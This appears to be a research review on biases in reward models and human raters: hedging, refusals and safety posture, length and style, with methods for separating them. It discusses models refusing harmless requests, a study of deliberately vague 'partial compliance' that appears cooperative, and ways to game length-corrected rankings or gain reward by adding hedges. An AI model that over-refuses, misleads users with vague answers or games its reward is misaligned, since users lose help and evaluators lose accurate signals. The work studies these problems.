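| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated plainly | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |
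| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |

A good evaluator would have a high percentage in the first column, but all five reward models usually preferred the wrong answer without the hedge. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and dataset was AllenAI's model on general knowledge, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time. The second column is more worrying because three of the five models chose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one more than half the time.

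Adding back the 9.4 points DeBERTa lost gives an accuracy of about 50% on plain answers. It had little accuracy to lose, so the small fall is not a sign of fairness. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found that the same reward model heavily penalized uncertainty, with average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for weakeners. But they scored openings such as "I think it's" without an answer, so the scores don't show how much hedging affects the reward relative to correctness.

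A reward model can reward a hedge on a wrong answer for the right reason only if it detects the mistake. Fein and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions on which each model had scored a wrong answer above the correct one when neither was hedged. On these questions, the four newer models still scored the correct answer higher without the hedge in 74% to 94% of cases on average. Their penalty for hedging depended only weakly on how highly they scored the answer.

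The test used one hedge, which combines two expressions of doubt and makes a very short answer much longer. The test had no placebo opening, so some of the penalty could be for the extra words. Length is unlikely to explain the whole penalty, given how consistently the newer models chose the plain version.

#### Removing the dislike of hedges

Fein and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models without retraining them. Like BiasReducer, their correction removes a direction from the model's internal state, here the average state for hedged answers minus the average for plain ones. The fall in accuracy shrank to less than 2 points for every model, and DeBERTa and the small Qwen model became slightly more accurate when the correct answer was hedged. After the correction, the models gave the higher score to the hedged version of a wrong answer 46% to 70% of the time on average. Their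 mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

A second experiment shows the risk of removing too much. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They then correlated that label with whether the model had picked the correct answer, since a useful evaluator should favour high confidence mainly when it is right.

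| Reward model | Original | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Removing the directions for the three labels helped the larger Qwen model but discarded useful information from the two Llama models. The Llama models' preference for confident labels was partly justified, because it was stronger when they were right.

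The same paper tested three factors besides length and hedging. The order of the options affected every reward model's accuracy, and removing a direction often reduced the effect. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Removing a direction didn't solve this, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. Scores correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models.

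### How people respond to hedges

People may dislike a hedged answer and still make better decisions because of it. Studies therefore need to measure preference, trust and the accuracy of that trust separately.

Zhou and colleagues measured trust by showing 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and only the beginning of an AI system's answer to each. Participants could rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of openings that expressed certainty, nearly 90% of plain openings such as "The answer is", and about 10% of openings that expressed uncertainty. People apparently take an unhedged answer as a confident one, so removing a hedge may increase trust as much as adding "I'm certain".

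To test whether this trust was accurate, the team had new groups of 25 play 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. Participants earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up.

| Version of the game | Rounds 1–20 | Rounds 21–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers sound certain in the early rounds | 76% | 86% |
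| Five correct answers sound uncertain in the early rounds | 66% | 98% |

The percentages show how often people made the right choice. In a third version, where confident answers were always right and hedged ones always wrong, people averaged 97%. Unnecessary hedges did more harm at first than false confidence, but people recovered completely. After false confidence, people were still making mistakes in the later rounds, even though the wording was reliable again. The groups were small, the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, and no real chatbot's hedges match its errors as perfectly as those in the third version.

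In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". One group of people rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The uncertain answers received the lowest quality ratings, and the correlation between assertiveness and quality across all answers was 0.68.

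Crowdworkers also missed more factual errors in assertive answers, judging by the researchers' own checks of 300 examples. They reported more factual errors in uncertain answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The uncertain tone seems to have made crowdworkers suspicious of answers that were more accurate.

The quality ratings are weaker evidence about hedging, because the models wrote new answers instead of editing old ones. The instruction to sound uncertain raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24% and produced shorter answers with fewer claims. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote that it didn't know much about that and described ordinary gin. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main analysis of errors, but the other differences remained. People may have rated the uncertain answers low because they were less useful.

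Zhou and colleagues also examined the datasets behind the DeBERTa reward model. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, a gap the team attributes to a human bias against uncertainty. Raters who cared only about accuracy could produce the same gap, because hedged answers are often wrong. When the team tested language models on exam questions, 32% of answers with weakeners were correct, compared with 53% of answers with strengtheners.

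Neither study shows whether people dislike a hedge when everything else in the answer stays the same. To find out, an experimenter could give raters the four versions from the crossed design, without a reference answer. One group would say which version is better. Each rater in another group would see a single version and decide whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

### Why a flat reward or penalty is wrong

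The scores in the crossed design also determine when a language model learns to hedge. Let p be the probability that its answer is correct. Under Model A's scores, the average reward is

- 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 for a plain answer
- 1p + 0(1 − p) = p for a hedged answer.

Hedging scores higher when p is below 2/3, so the language model does best by hedging the answers it is least likely to get right. If Model A scored unhedged wrong answers −5 instead of −2, the threshold would rise to 5/6, which might suit medical advice. Model B subtracts 1 point for a hedge regardless of p, so the language model scores highest by never hedging. A fixed bonus would teach it to hedge everything, and readers could no longer tell which answers to check.

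Model A's scores help only if the language model can estimate, at least roughly, when it is likely to be wrong and can express that uncertainty. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict the sentence. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over the sentences that contained it. This method allows a model to use "perhaps" differently from people, as long as it uses the word consistently.

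Most models did not use hedges very consistently. A hedge's average confidence on one dataset predicted confidence on new questions from that dataset with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a 0-to-1 scale. On other datasets, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. Different hedges also indicated similar confidence, so a reader would learn little from seeing "possibly" instead of "probably".

Whether a sentence contained a hedge was more informative than how the hedge was worded. When Liu and Cohan included sentences without hedges as a separate category, the confidence ranking of the categories was fairly stable across datasets. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings was 0.88 with this category and 0.27 without it. Most of the other models also showed a clear drop when it was removed.

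Penalizing all hedges would therefore discourage the most consistent signal from these models, which is whether they hedge at all. Rewarding every hedge would encourage wording that is often a poor guide to the model's confidence. Consistency across answers is also an imperfect measure of confidence. A model that gives the same false date every time counts as fully confident, so training it to hedge only when its answers vary would leave that mistake unhedged. Scoring hedges against the correct answer, as the crossed design does, would detect the mistake.

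## Editing safety posture

A cautious safety posture expresses concern about what might happen if the user gets an answer, whereas a hedge expresses doubt about a claim. An editor can add or remove that concern in several ways, some of which also remove information the user asked for.

### The parts of a cautious response

Suppose a user asks, "Where should I keep my codeine tablets?" Codeine is an opioid painkiller that some people misuse, so a chatbot might treat this ordinary question with suspicion. Its response can express caution through seven parts:

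| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal statement | I can't help with that. |
| Reason | My guidelines don't allow me to discuss opioids. |
| Warning | Codeine can be dangerous. |
| Moral comment | Misusing medicines is wrong. |
| Tone | I'm sorry, I know this must be frustrating. |
| Offer of alternatives | I'd be happy to help with something else. |
| Amount of help | Keep the tablets in a locked cupboard. |

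Only the amount of help changes what the user can do, but the other parts of safety posture can include help by accident. For example, the warning "children have been poisoned by tablets from unlocked cupboards" implies that the user should lock the cupboard. An editor adding a warning should use one that contains no practical advice, such as "codeine can be dangerous."

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, used a finer version of this division to classify 3,200 responses from 16 models to harmful prompts. They judged each response by what it delivered, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway. They also sorted the reasons models gave for refusing into three groups, which were the model's abilities, its provider's rules, and ethics. Most of the models usually gave ethical reasons, which place the blame on the user.

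Their scheme distinguishes between offering an alternative and supplying one. "I can help with something else" only offers an alternative, while a paragraph about safe disposal supplies one. This distinction is hard to automate. On 77 refusals, an LLM's labels matched human labels 96% of the time for offers but only 83% of the time for supplied alternatives, so a person should check whether an edited refusal contains new help.

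### Four responses to one question

The codeine question could receive any of these responses:

| Posture | Response | Pieces of storage advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain help | Keep them in their original packet, in a cool, dry cupboard that locks. Avoid the bathroom, because steam can damage them. | 4 |
| Help with a warning | The same text, followed by "Codeine can be dangerous." | 4 |
| Partial help | Keep them somewhere cool and dry. | 1 |
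| Refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't help with questions about opioids. | 0 |

If raters prefer the first response to the last, they may dislike the refusal or want to know where to keep the tablets. Only the comparison between the first two responses isolates a change in posture, because both contain the same advice.

An experimenter can separate posture from information by writing each amount of advice both with and without a refusal statement. A response with all four pieces of advice can still begin, "I can't advise you about opioids, but in general…" A response with no advice can change the subject instead of refusing, as in "Codeine is a painkiller that many people keep at home." The scores below are invented.

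| Advice | No refusal statement | Refusal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Four pieces | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| One piece | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| None | −0.6 | −0.9 |

Moving from plain help to a refusal with no advice lowers the score by 2.9 points. With the advice held fixed, the refusal statement accounts for only 0.3 to 0.5 points. The rest comes from losing the advice, so the reward model is mostly rewarding useful answers. A developer who saw only the 2.9-point drop could overestimate how much the model penalizes refusals.

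The editor should start with the full answer and delete advice from it. An editor who started with a refusal would have to write the answer from scratch, and different editors would write different answers. For the same reason, a placebo rewrite suits this edit better than a double rewrite, which would have to restore the deleted advice.

When a request is harmful, the experimenter can withhold the help in every version and vary only the apology, the reason or the moral comment. The editor still has to check that the edits don't add help, as happened when a refusal about sneaking into a concert came to include common mistakes that get people caught.

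### The experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!*

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate responses ranging from refusal to full help. The 20 questions were neutral, such as "How do vaccines work?", and each came with a harmless and a malicious motivation. For the vaccine question, participants imagined being either a medical student or someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines don't work.

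Each participant rated eight responses, which gives 3,840 query-response pairs. Four of the eight were full answers, and the other four each used a different refusal strategy. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, calculated from the paper's regression.

| Strategy | Refusal statement? | Information supplied | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | No | Complete answer | 5.5 | 2.3 |
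| Partial compliance | No | General points without usable details | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Explained refusal | Yes | Only the reason for refusing | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | Yes | Something on a related, safer topic | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | Yes | None | 2.1 | 5.2 |

Zheng and colleagues report that partial compliance reduces negative perceptions by more than 50% compared with direct refusal. The percentage compares how far ratings for each fall below those for full compliance. Direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance by 1.41, which is 59% less. Across the seven measures in that regression, including helpfulness and willingness to use the chatbot again, the reduction ranges from 59% to 84%.

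The strategies differ in both manner and content, so some comparisons are more informative than others:

- **Direct and explained refusals** both withhold the answer. They differ mainly in manner, and the explanation was worth about 0.8 points of satisfaction.
- **Full and partial compliance** both lack a refusal statement. They differ mainly in content, and the missing details cost 1.4 points.
- **Partial compliance and direct refusal** differ in both. The gap of 2.0 points combines the value of some general information with the effect of not saying "I can't".

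The experiment therefore can't show why people preferred partial compliance to the other refusals. A sixth strategy that states a refusal and then gives the same general information would help. Redirection is similar, but its information is about a different topic. GPT-4o also wrote all five responses from scratch, so they may differ in length and wording.

The instruction for partial compliance was to write responses that appear cooperative but are "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", without mentioning what they leave out. Participants nevertheless rated these responses slightly more transparent than explained refusals (4.4 compared with 4.3), but they could only judge how transparent a response seemed. Someone who asked how to store codeine and read "somewhere cool and dry" might be satisfied and never learn that it should be locked away, whereas a refusal would at least prompt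 them to ask a pharmacist.

#### What the reward models preferred

Zheng and colleagues also scored the five strategies with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. They used their neutral questions and 440 questions, taken from another dataset, that sound harmful but can be harmless in context. They presented each question alone, with a harmless motivation, and with a malicious motivation.

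On the neutral questions, most of the six evaluators favoured full and partial compliance when the motivation was harmless, and direct and explained refusals when it was malicious. They agreed less on the questions that sounded harmful. Two of the reward models, QRM-Gemma and Tulu, ranked full compliance first whatever the motivation, while the others ranked it lower.

The paper also reports that partial compliance was often the least favoured refusal strategy in all conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the result for neutral questions and harmless motivations. It concludes that reward models conflict with user preferences. That would be a fault when the motivation is harmless. But user satisfaction is a poor standard for a reward model when someone says they want to know which identity documents to present to impersonate another person. The participants rated how well a response served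 their assigned motivation, so a reward model trained for safety should sometimes disagree with them.

### Refusal statements in training data

A refusal statement such as "I can't help with that" also affects what a model learns from a refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each of 256 responses to harmful requests into a refusal statement and a rationale (the reason for refusing). They then trained language models to imitate different versions of these responses, mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers, without using preference pairs.

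They then tested whether the models would answer harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, such as "Where can I shoot a good photo?" The table gives the share of requests that two of the four models in the main experiments answered. The harmful requests come from the test sets AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, listed in that order.

| Training responses | Llama 8B, harmless | Llama 8B, harmful | Mistral 7B, harmless | Mistral 7B, harmful |
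|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 40% | 2%, 2% | 52% | 1%, 0% |
| Statement only | 46% | 3%, 2% | 55% | 5%, 1% |
| Rationale only | 65% | 2%, 6% | 76% | 4%, 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 75% | 4%, 5% | 84% | 6%, 8% |

Deleting the statement made both models much more likely to answer harmless questions, even though none of the training responses gave the help requested. The models still usually did not help with harmful requests. When asked how to blow up a house, the Llama model trained on rationales replied that doing so was illegal and dangerous, without saying "I can't".

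Safety suffered slightly, with harmful compliance rising by a few points in three of the four comparisons between the first and third rows. But on four tests that use trickier wording to get around a model's safeguards, the two versions were nearly equal, with average harmful compliance of 20% and 21% for Llama and 15% and 16% for Mistral.

Kim and Kim conclude that refusal statements drive false refusals. Their own controls suggest a narrower explanation:

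| Change to Llama's training responses | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| Rationale only | 65% |
| Refusal statement at the end | 56% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusal statements at the start | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!" at the start | 45% |
| Refusal statement at the start | 40% |

"Thank you for asking!" serves as a placebo because it has nothing to do with safety. It accounts for 20 of the 25 points between the first and last rows, so most of the harm seems to come from starting every safety response the same way, whatever the opening means. Presumably the model learns to link alarming words with the fixed opening, and the opening with a refusal. Varying the refusal statement, or moving it to the end, weakens that link.

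Another experiment added the refusal statement only to training responses whose requests contained a particular word, such as "shoot" or "steal". Models then answered fewer harmless questions containing that word. For "shoot", the share answered fell from 88% to 72%, but it stayed at 88% to 90% when the statement was added for other words. For "money", the share fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the statement was added for any of the other four words, so only six points of the drop, or three of the 50 questions, are specific to "money".

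### Users, safety raters and LLM judges

Preference datasets differ in whether refusals tend to be preferred. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders to find recurring differences between the two responses in each pair, then estimated how each difference changed a response's chance of being preferred, adjusting for length. They left out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions.

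In data from Chatbot Arena, where voters ask their own questions, refusing the request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points, the strongest preference found in that data. The researchers read the pairs with the clearest refusals and found that the refusal was usually a correct response to a toxic request, while the other response often contained unsafe content, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response.

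In HH-RLHF, whose raters judged helpfulness or harmlessness, the effect is reversed. Complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. Arena voters and HH-RLHF raters had different instructions and prompts, so the contrast doesn't show that they have different values. A rater judging harmlessness has a reason to reject toxic content that an Arena voter who requested it would want.

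These votes affect the reward models trained on them. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on Arena data chose the best of four responses in only 8.9% of the safety tests in RewardBench 2, well below the 25% expected from guessing. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, the figure rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the other tests. A small set of labels therefore caused much of the poor safety performance, but we can't tell from this result what voters disliked about the refusals, because the competing responses also supplied the content the voters had asked for.

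*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared Arena users with two LLM judges on the same 49,938 pairs. It used a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from technical ones, such as "I don't have access to current news", and from disclaimers, which add a caveat but still answer at least in part. Ethical refusals won 8% of the time with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama 3 70B.

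Those figures exaggerate the disagreement because users called many more ties. For ethical refusals, users and GPT-4o recorded almost the same share of losses, 51% and 50%, but users called a tie 41% of the time and GPT-4o only 19%. Counting ties as half a win gives a fairer comparison:

| Type of response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 52% | 50% | 50% |
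| Technical refusal | 36% | 34% | 29% |
| Ethical refusal | 29% | 41% | 35% |

The two judges still favoured ethical refusals more than users did, by 12 and 6 points respectively, but did not favour refusing over answering. Pasch calls the difference between judges and users a moderation bias and takes no position on which is right. Both judges date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

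After adjusting for length, a disclaimer on ethical grounds lowered a response's win rate among users by 6 points, and an ethical refusal lowered it by 32. This suggests that users object more to missing help than to expressions of caution. The evidence is indirect because disclaimers and refusals appear in response to different requests. Comparing edited versions of the same answer, such as the first two responses about codeine, would test this explanation directly.

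### Analysing labels by type of request

Whether a refusal is better than help depends on the request. Suppose an experimenter has 50 pairs for harmless requests and 50 for harmful ones, each with a helpful version and a refusal. The invented figures show how often each evaluator prefers the refusal:

| Evaluator | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 5% | 95% | 50% |
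| Reward model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reward model B | 95% | 5% | 50% |

The raters and both reward models have a skew of 50%, although reward model A ignores the request and reward model B nearly always prefers the wrong response. The overall skew also depends on the mix of requests. If 90% of them were harmless, the raters' skew would fall to 14% without any change in their preferences.

Real data can hide opposite effects in the same way. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, deflecting a question or expressing uncertainty instead of answering directly lowered the win rate by 14 points, and so did going along with a violent or illegal request. Raters penalised both too little help and too much, which fits Oprea and Bâra's finding that refusals were nearly as common among the dataset's chosen responses as among its rejected ones.

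*Let Them Down Easy!* contains another example. The abstract says that motivation had a "negligible impact" on how people saw the responses. In one of the regressions behind this claim, a malicious motivation changed the average rating for ethical appropriateness by only 0.07 points. Adding up the coefficients of a more detailed regression in the same paper gives the ratings for each motivation:

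| Response | Harmless motivation | Malicious motivation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 6.1 | 5.8 | −0.3 |
| Partial compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 | −0.2 |
| Redirection | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| Explained refusal | 4.2 | 4.8 | +0.6 |
| Direct refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 | +1.1 |

A malicious motivation made full help seem slightly less appropriate and a direct refusal considerably more appropriate. These differences almost cancel because half of the ratings were for full answers. Satisfaction with direct and explained refusals was also higher when the motivation was malicious. Zheng and colleagues instead conclude from the detailed regression that people reacted more negatively to refusals when their motivation was malicious. But that regression included motivation, response strategy and whether the two matched. In this design, motivation and strategy together determine whether they matched,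 so the regression can't separate the three effects. Its individual coefficients are therefore not meaningful, although their sums are.

Full compliance still received the highest rating in both columns. This is unsurprising for questions like "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", where the answer does little to help anyone cause harm. Requests for dangerous instructions might give a different result. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) found that in Arena data, the penalty for refusing was smaller for highly sensitive requests, such as those involving illegal content. Detailed refusals that fitted the context also did better.

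Two types of request are therefore too few. An experiment should separate at least four:

| Type of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Plainly harmless | What are the benefits of a balanced diet? |
| Harmless but alarming | How do I blow up a balloon? |
| Dependent on motivation | What documents are needed to verify someone's identity? |
| Harmful | How do I blow up a house? |

Someone who sees only the request and any stated motivation should assign the request's type before editing begins, because a labeller who has already read a refusal may find the request more suspicious. The experimenter can then report the effect of each part of the posture for each type, such as the effect of a warning on harmless but alarming requests. Anyone who needs a single figure should weight these results by how often each type occurs where the model will be used, and state the weights.

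## Separating factors that change together

Adding "Codeine can be dangerous" to an answer makes its safety posture more cautious. It also makes the answer four words longer, and a script that counts hedges would probably count "can" as one. If a reward model then scores the answer lower, the cause could be the caution, the length or the hedge.

### Side effects to expect

| Edit | Likely side effect | Evidence |
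|---|---|---|
| Add a warning | Adds words | Certain, unless the editor cuts something else |
| Add a warning | Adds hedges such as "can" and "may" | Expected only |
| Shorten the answer | Removes hedges | Indirect |
| Shorten the answer | Removes warnings | Expected only |
| Add or remove lists and headings | Changes the length | Measured |
| Insert hedges into existing text | Adds words | Certain |
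| Generate a new answer that sounds uncertain | Shortens the answer and produces more refusals | Measured |
| Replace the answer with a refusal | Shortens the answer and removes lists | Expected only |

In RM-Bench, removing the Markdown shortened the answers in every domain. The length measurement for newly generated answers comes from Hosking and colleagues' instruction to sound uncertain. Hedged answers can therefore be longer or shorter, depending on how the experimenter makes the edit.

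The evidence that shortening removes hedges is weaker. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models wrote longer answers when they were unsure, because they hedged, qualified and elaborated more. An editor who shortens such an answer will probably cut some of the hedges, but the research covers only how models write.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose an experimenter writes four versions of one response, and a reward model gives them these invented scores:

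| | Plain | Hedged | Effect of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Long | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Effect of length | +0.6 | +1.0 | |

Now suppose the experimenter has only the long hedged version and asks a language model to shorten it. The model also drops the hedges, producing the short plain version. The score falls from 0.5 to 0.0, so shortening seems to lower the score by 0.5 points. If the model had kept the hedges, the score would have fallen to −0.5, so dropping them hid half of the 1.0-point effect of length.

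A placebo rewrite wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would keep the length and the hedges, and so score about 0.5, like the original. A double rewrite might help. If the rewriter lengthens the short plain version without restoring the hedges, the comparison gives 0.6, which is the correct effect of length for plain responses but not for the original hedged response.

With all four scores, the experimenter can calculate three quantities:

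- **Average effect of length:** (0.6 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.8
- **Average effect of hedging:** (−0.5 − 0.1) / 2 = −0.3
- **Interaction:** 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4

The interaction is the amount by which one factor changes the effect of the other. The hedging column gives the same result, since −0.1 − (−0.5) = 0.4. This reward model penalises hedges heavily in short responses and hardly at all in long ones, so the average of −0.3 alone would describe neither case well.

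The averages also give hedged and plain responses equal weight. If 80% of the responses in a dataset contain hedges, the average effect of length in that dataset is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92.

With raters or an LLM judge, it is better to convert win rates to score differences before looking for an interaction. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an edit that adds 1 point to a response's score raises a win rate of 50% to 73%, but a win rate of 88% only to 95%. Comparing win rates would make the edit look more effective in the first case, although its effect on the score is the same in both.

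### Editing every combination

Writing all four versions is called a factorial design. The earlier examples used this approach to separate hedging from correctness and refusal statements from advice. It is the most informative remedy because the experimenter sets both factors instead of assuming that one stays constant.

The main drawback is that the number of versions doubles with each added factor. Varying length, format, hedging and safety posture at two levels each gives 16 versions per response, so 100 responses require 1,600 texts, all of which need checking. A carefully chosen half of the 16 versions is enough to estimate the four average effects if interactions among three factors are negligible, but the experimenter then can't distinguish some of the two-factor interactions from each other.

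Detecting an interaction also takes much more data than detecting an average effect. If the four scores in the example have equal and independent random errors, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of either average effect. The interaction is also half as large as the effect of length, so detecting it as reliably as the length effect takes 16 times as many responses. Scoring that many is practical with a reward model but rarely with human raters.

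Some combinations are also hard to write. A bare refusal contains no factual claim to hedge, and a 300-word refusal has to include reasons, warnings or advice. An experimenter can leave those combinations out and estimate the interaction only where all four versions make sense.

### Filler of matched length

If an edit must add words, the experimenter can add the same number of neutral words to the comparison version. Suppose a plain answer scores 0.0, the same answer with a seven-word hedge at the start scores −0.6, and the answer with a seven-word neutral opening scores −0.2. The effect of the hedge is the difference between the last two scores, −0.4, and the remaining −0.2 comes from adding seven words to the start.

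This needs only one extra version, but no filler is completely neutral. For example, the filler "Thank you for asking!" accounted for most of the harm that Kim and Kim had attributed to refusal statements. A reward model might reward politeness or penalize delay, so it helps to test two different fillers and check that they score about the same.

Filler is less useful when the length gap is large. Padding a ten-word refusal to match a 200-word answer produces text that nobody would write, and any padding that makes the refusal more natural, such as safety advice, also makes it more helpful.

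### Matching on measured features

An experimenter can also measure both versions after editing and keep only the pairs that match on the factors the edit was not meant to change. For a length edit, the experimenter might keep only pairs in which both versions have the same number of hedges.

Discarding pairs changes which responses the result describes. Suppose half of 1,000 responses contain hedges, and the rewriter removes hedges whenever it shortens a response. Matching then keeps only the 500 responses that never had hedges. The scores in the two-by-two table give an average length effect of 0.6 for those 500 responses, compared with 0.8 for the original 1,000.

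Matching can also remove useful information from a preference dataset. Lamparth and colleagues cite an evaluation of two ways to make reward models less sensitive to length, one of which balances the lengths in the training data. Both methods lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

### Regression adjustment

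Regression keeps all the pairs and estimates the factors' effects together. For edited pairs, a simple version is

change in score = a × (change in words) + b × (change in hedges) + error.

The coefficient a estimates the effect of one extra word with the number of hedges held fixed. Estimating it requires edits in which word count and number of hedges vary separately. If every shortened response loses exactly one hedge for every 50 words, no amount of data can separate a from b. A correlation of 0.9 between the two changes still makes the standard errors about 2.3 times as large as they would be with no correlation.

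The formula also leaves out the interaction. A regression with only the two average effects, fitted to the four scores in the two-by-two table, is off by 0.1 points on each. Measurement error can also distort the estimates. If a script misses half of the hedges, part of their effect can end up in the estimate for length.

#### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Two well-known chatbot rankings use regression in this way. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, predict the LLM judge's choices on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions with

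P(model beats baseline) = logistic(q + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + d).

Here q is the general difference between the two models, ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and d allows for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function levels off, so going from 500 to 600 extra words changes the prediction less than going from 0 to 100. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues remove the length term and recalculate the win rate.

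"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tests its length correction by prompting GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible, then comparing the results with the model's ordinary answers. Without the correction, the win rate ranged from 22.9% for concise answers to 64.3% for detailed ones. With it, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. Concise answers may still have lost because they left out useful information, and a length correction shouldn't remove that difference.

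Other results show that the correction is incomplete. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate varied from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to exploit the regression. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a basic version of the regression raised it to 25.9%. Nearly all the bad answers were very short, so the regression attributed their losses to length and predicted that longer answers would have done well. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

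They also compared the regression with a simpler method, which calculates separate win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, then averages them. The simpler method was even easier to exploit, because one group can contain very few answers. The same trick raised the averaged win rate by 40.8 percentage points.

#### Style control in Chatbot Arena

*Does style matter? Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, LMSYS, 2024) introduced a similar correction to Chatbot Arena. The correction adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, for the differences between the two answers in token length and in the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The length term is the difference divided by the total length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens matter more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

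Length had by far the largest coefficient of the four. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang warn that their results are observational. For example, explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make the answer both longer and better, and the regression would then attribute some of the improvement to length. They hoped to avoid this problem by running randomised trials, and controlled edits also address it.

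### Adjusting for something that the edit changes

Regression answers a different question if it adjusts for a feature that the edit itself changed. Such a feature is called a mediator, because part of the edit's effect passes through it. In the two-by-two example, asking for a shorter response also removed the hedges, and removing the hedges affected the score. The edit then has several effects, each of which answers a different question:

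| Question | Change in score |
|---|---|
| What happens if a developer applies this rewriter to long hedged responses? | −0.5 |
| What happens if the response gets shorter and keeps its hedges? | −1.0 |
| What happens if a response without hedges gets shorter? | −0.6 |

The −0.5 is the total effect of the edit. The other two are controlled direct effects, measured with the mediator held at a chosen level. They differ from each other because length and hedging interact, so an experimenter who reports a direct effect should also say whether the hedges were present.

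Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator between the choice of model and the judge's preference. Their corrected win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's. Users still receive the answers at their actual length, so the uncorrected rate better reflects which answers the judge prefers in practice.

The same distinction matters for hedging. An experimenter should remove the effect of the extra words when testing whether a reward model penalizes expressions of doubt, but keep it when predicting whether a language model in training will gain reward by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The effect belongs in that prediction because adding the phrase also adds words.

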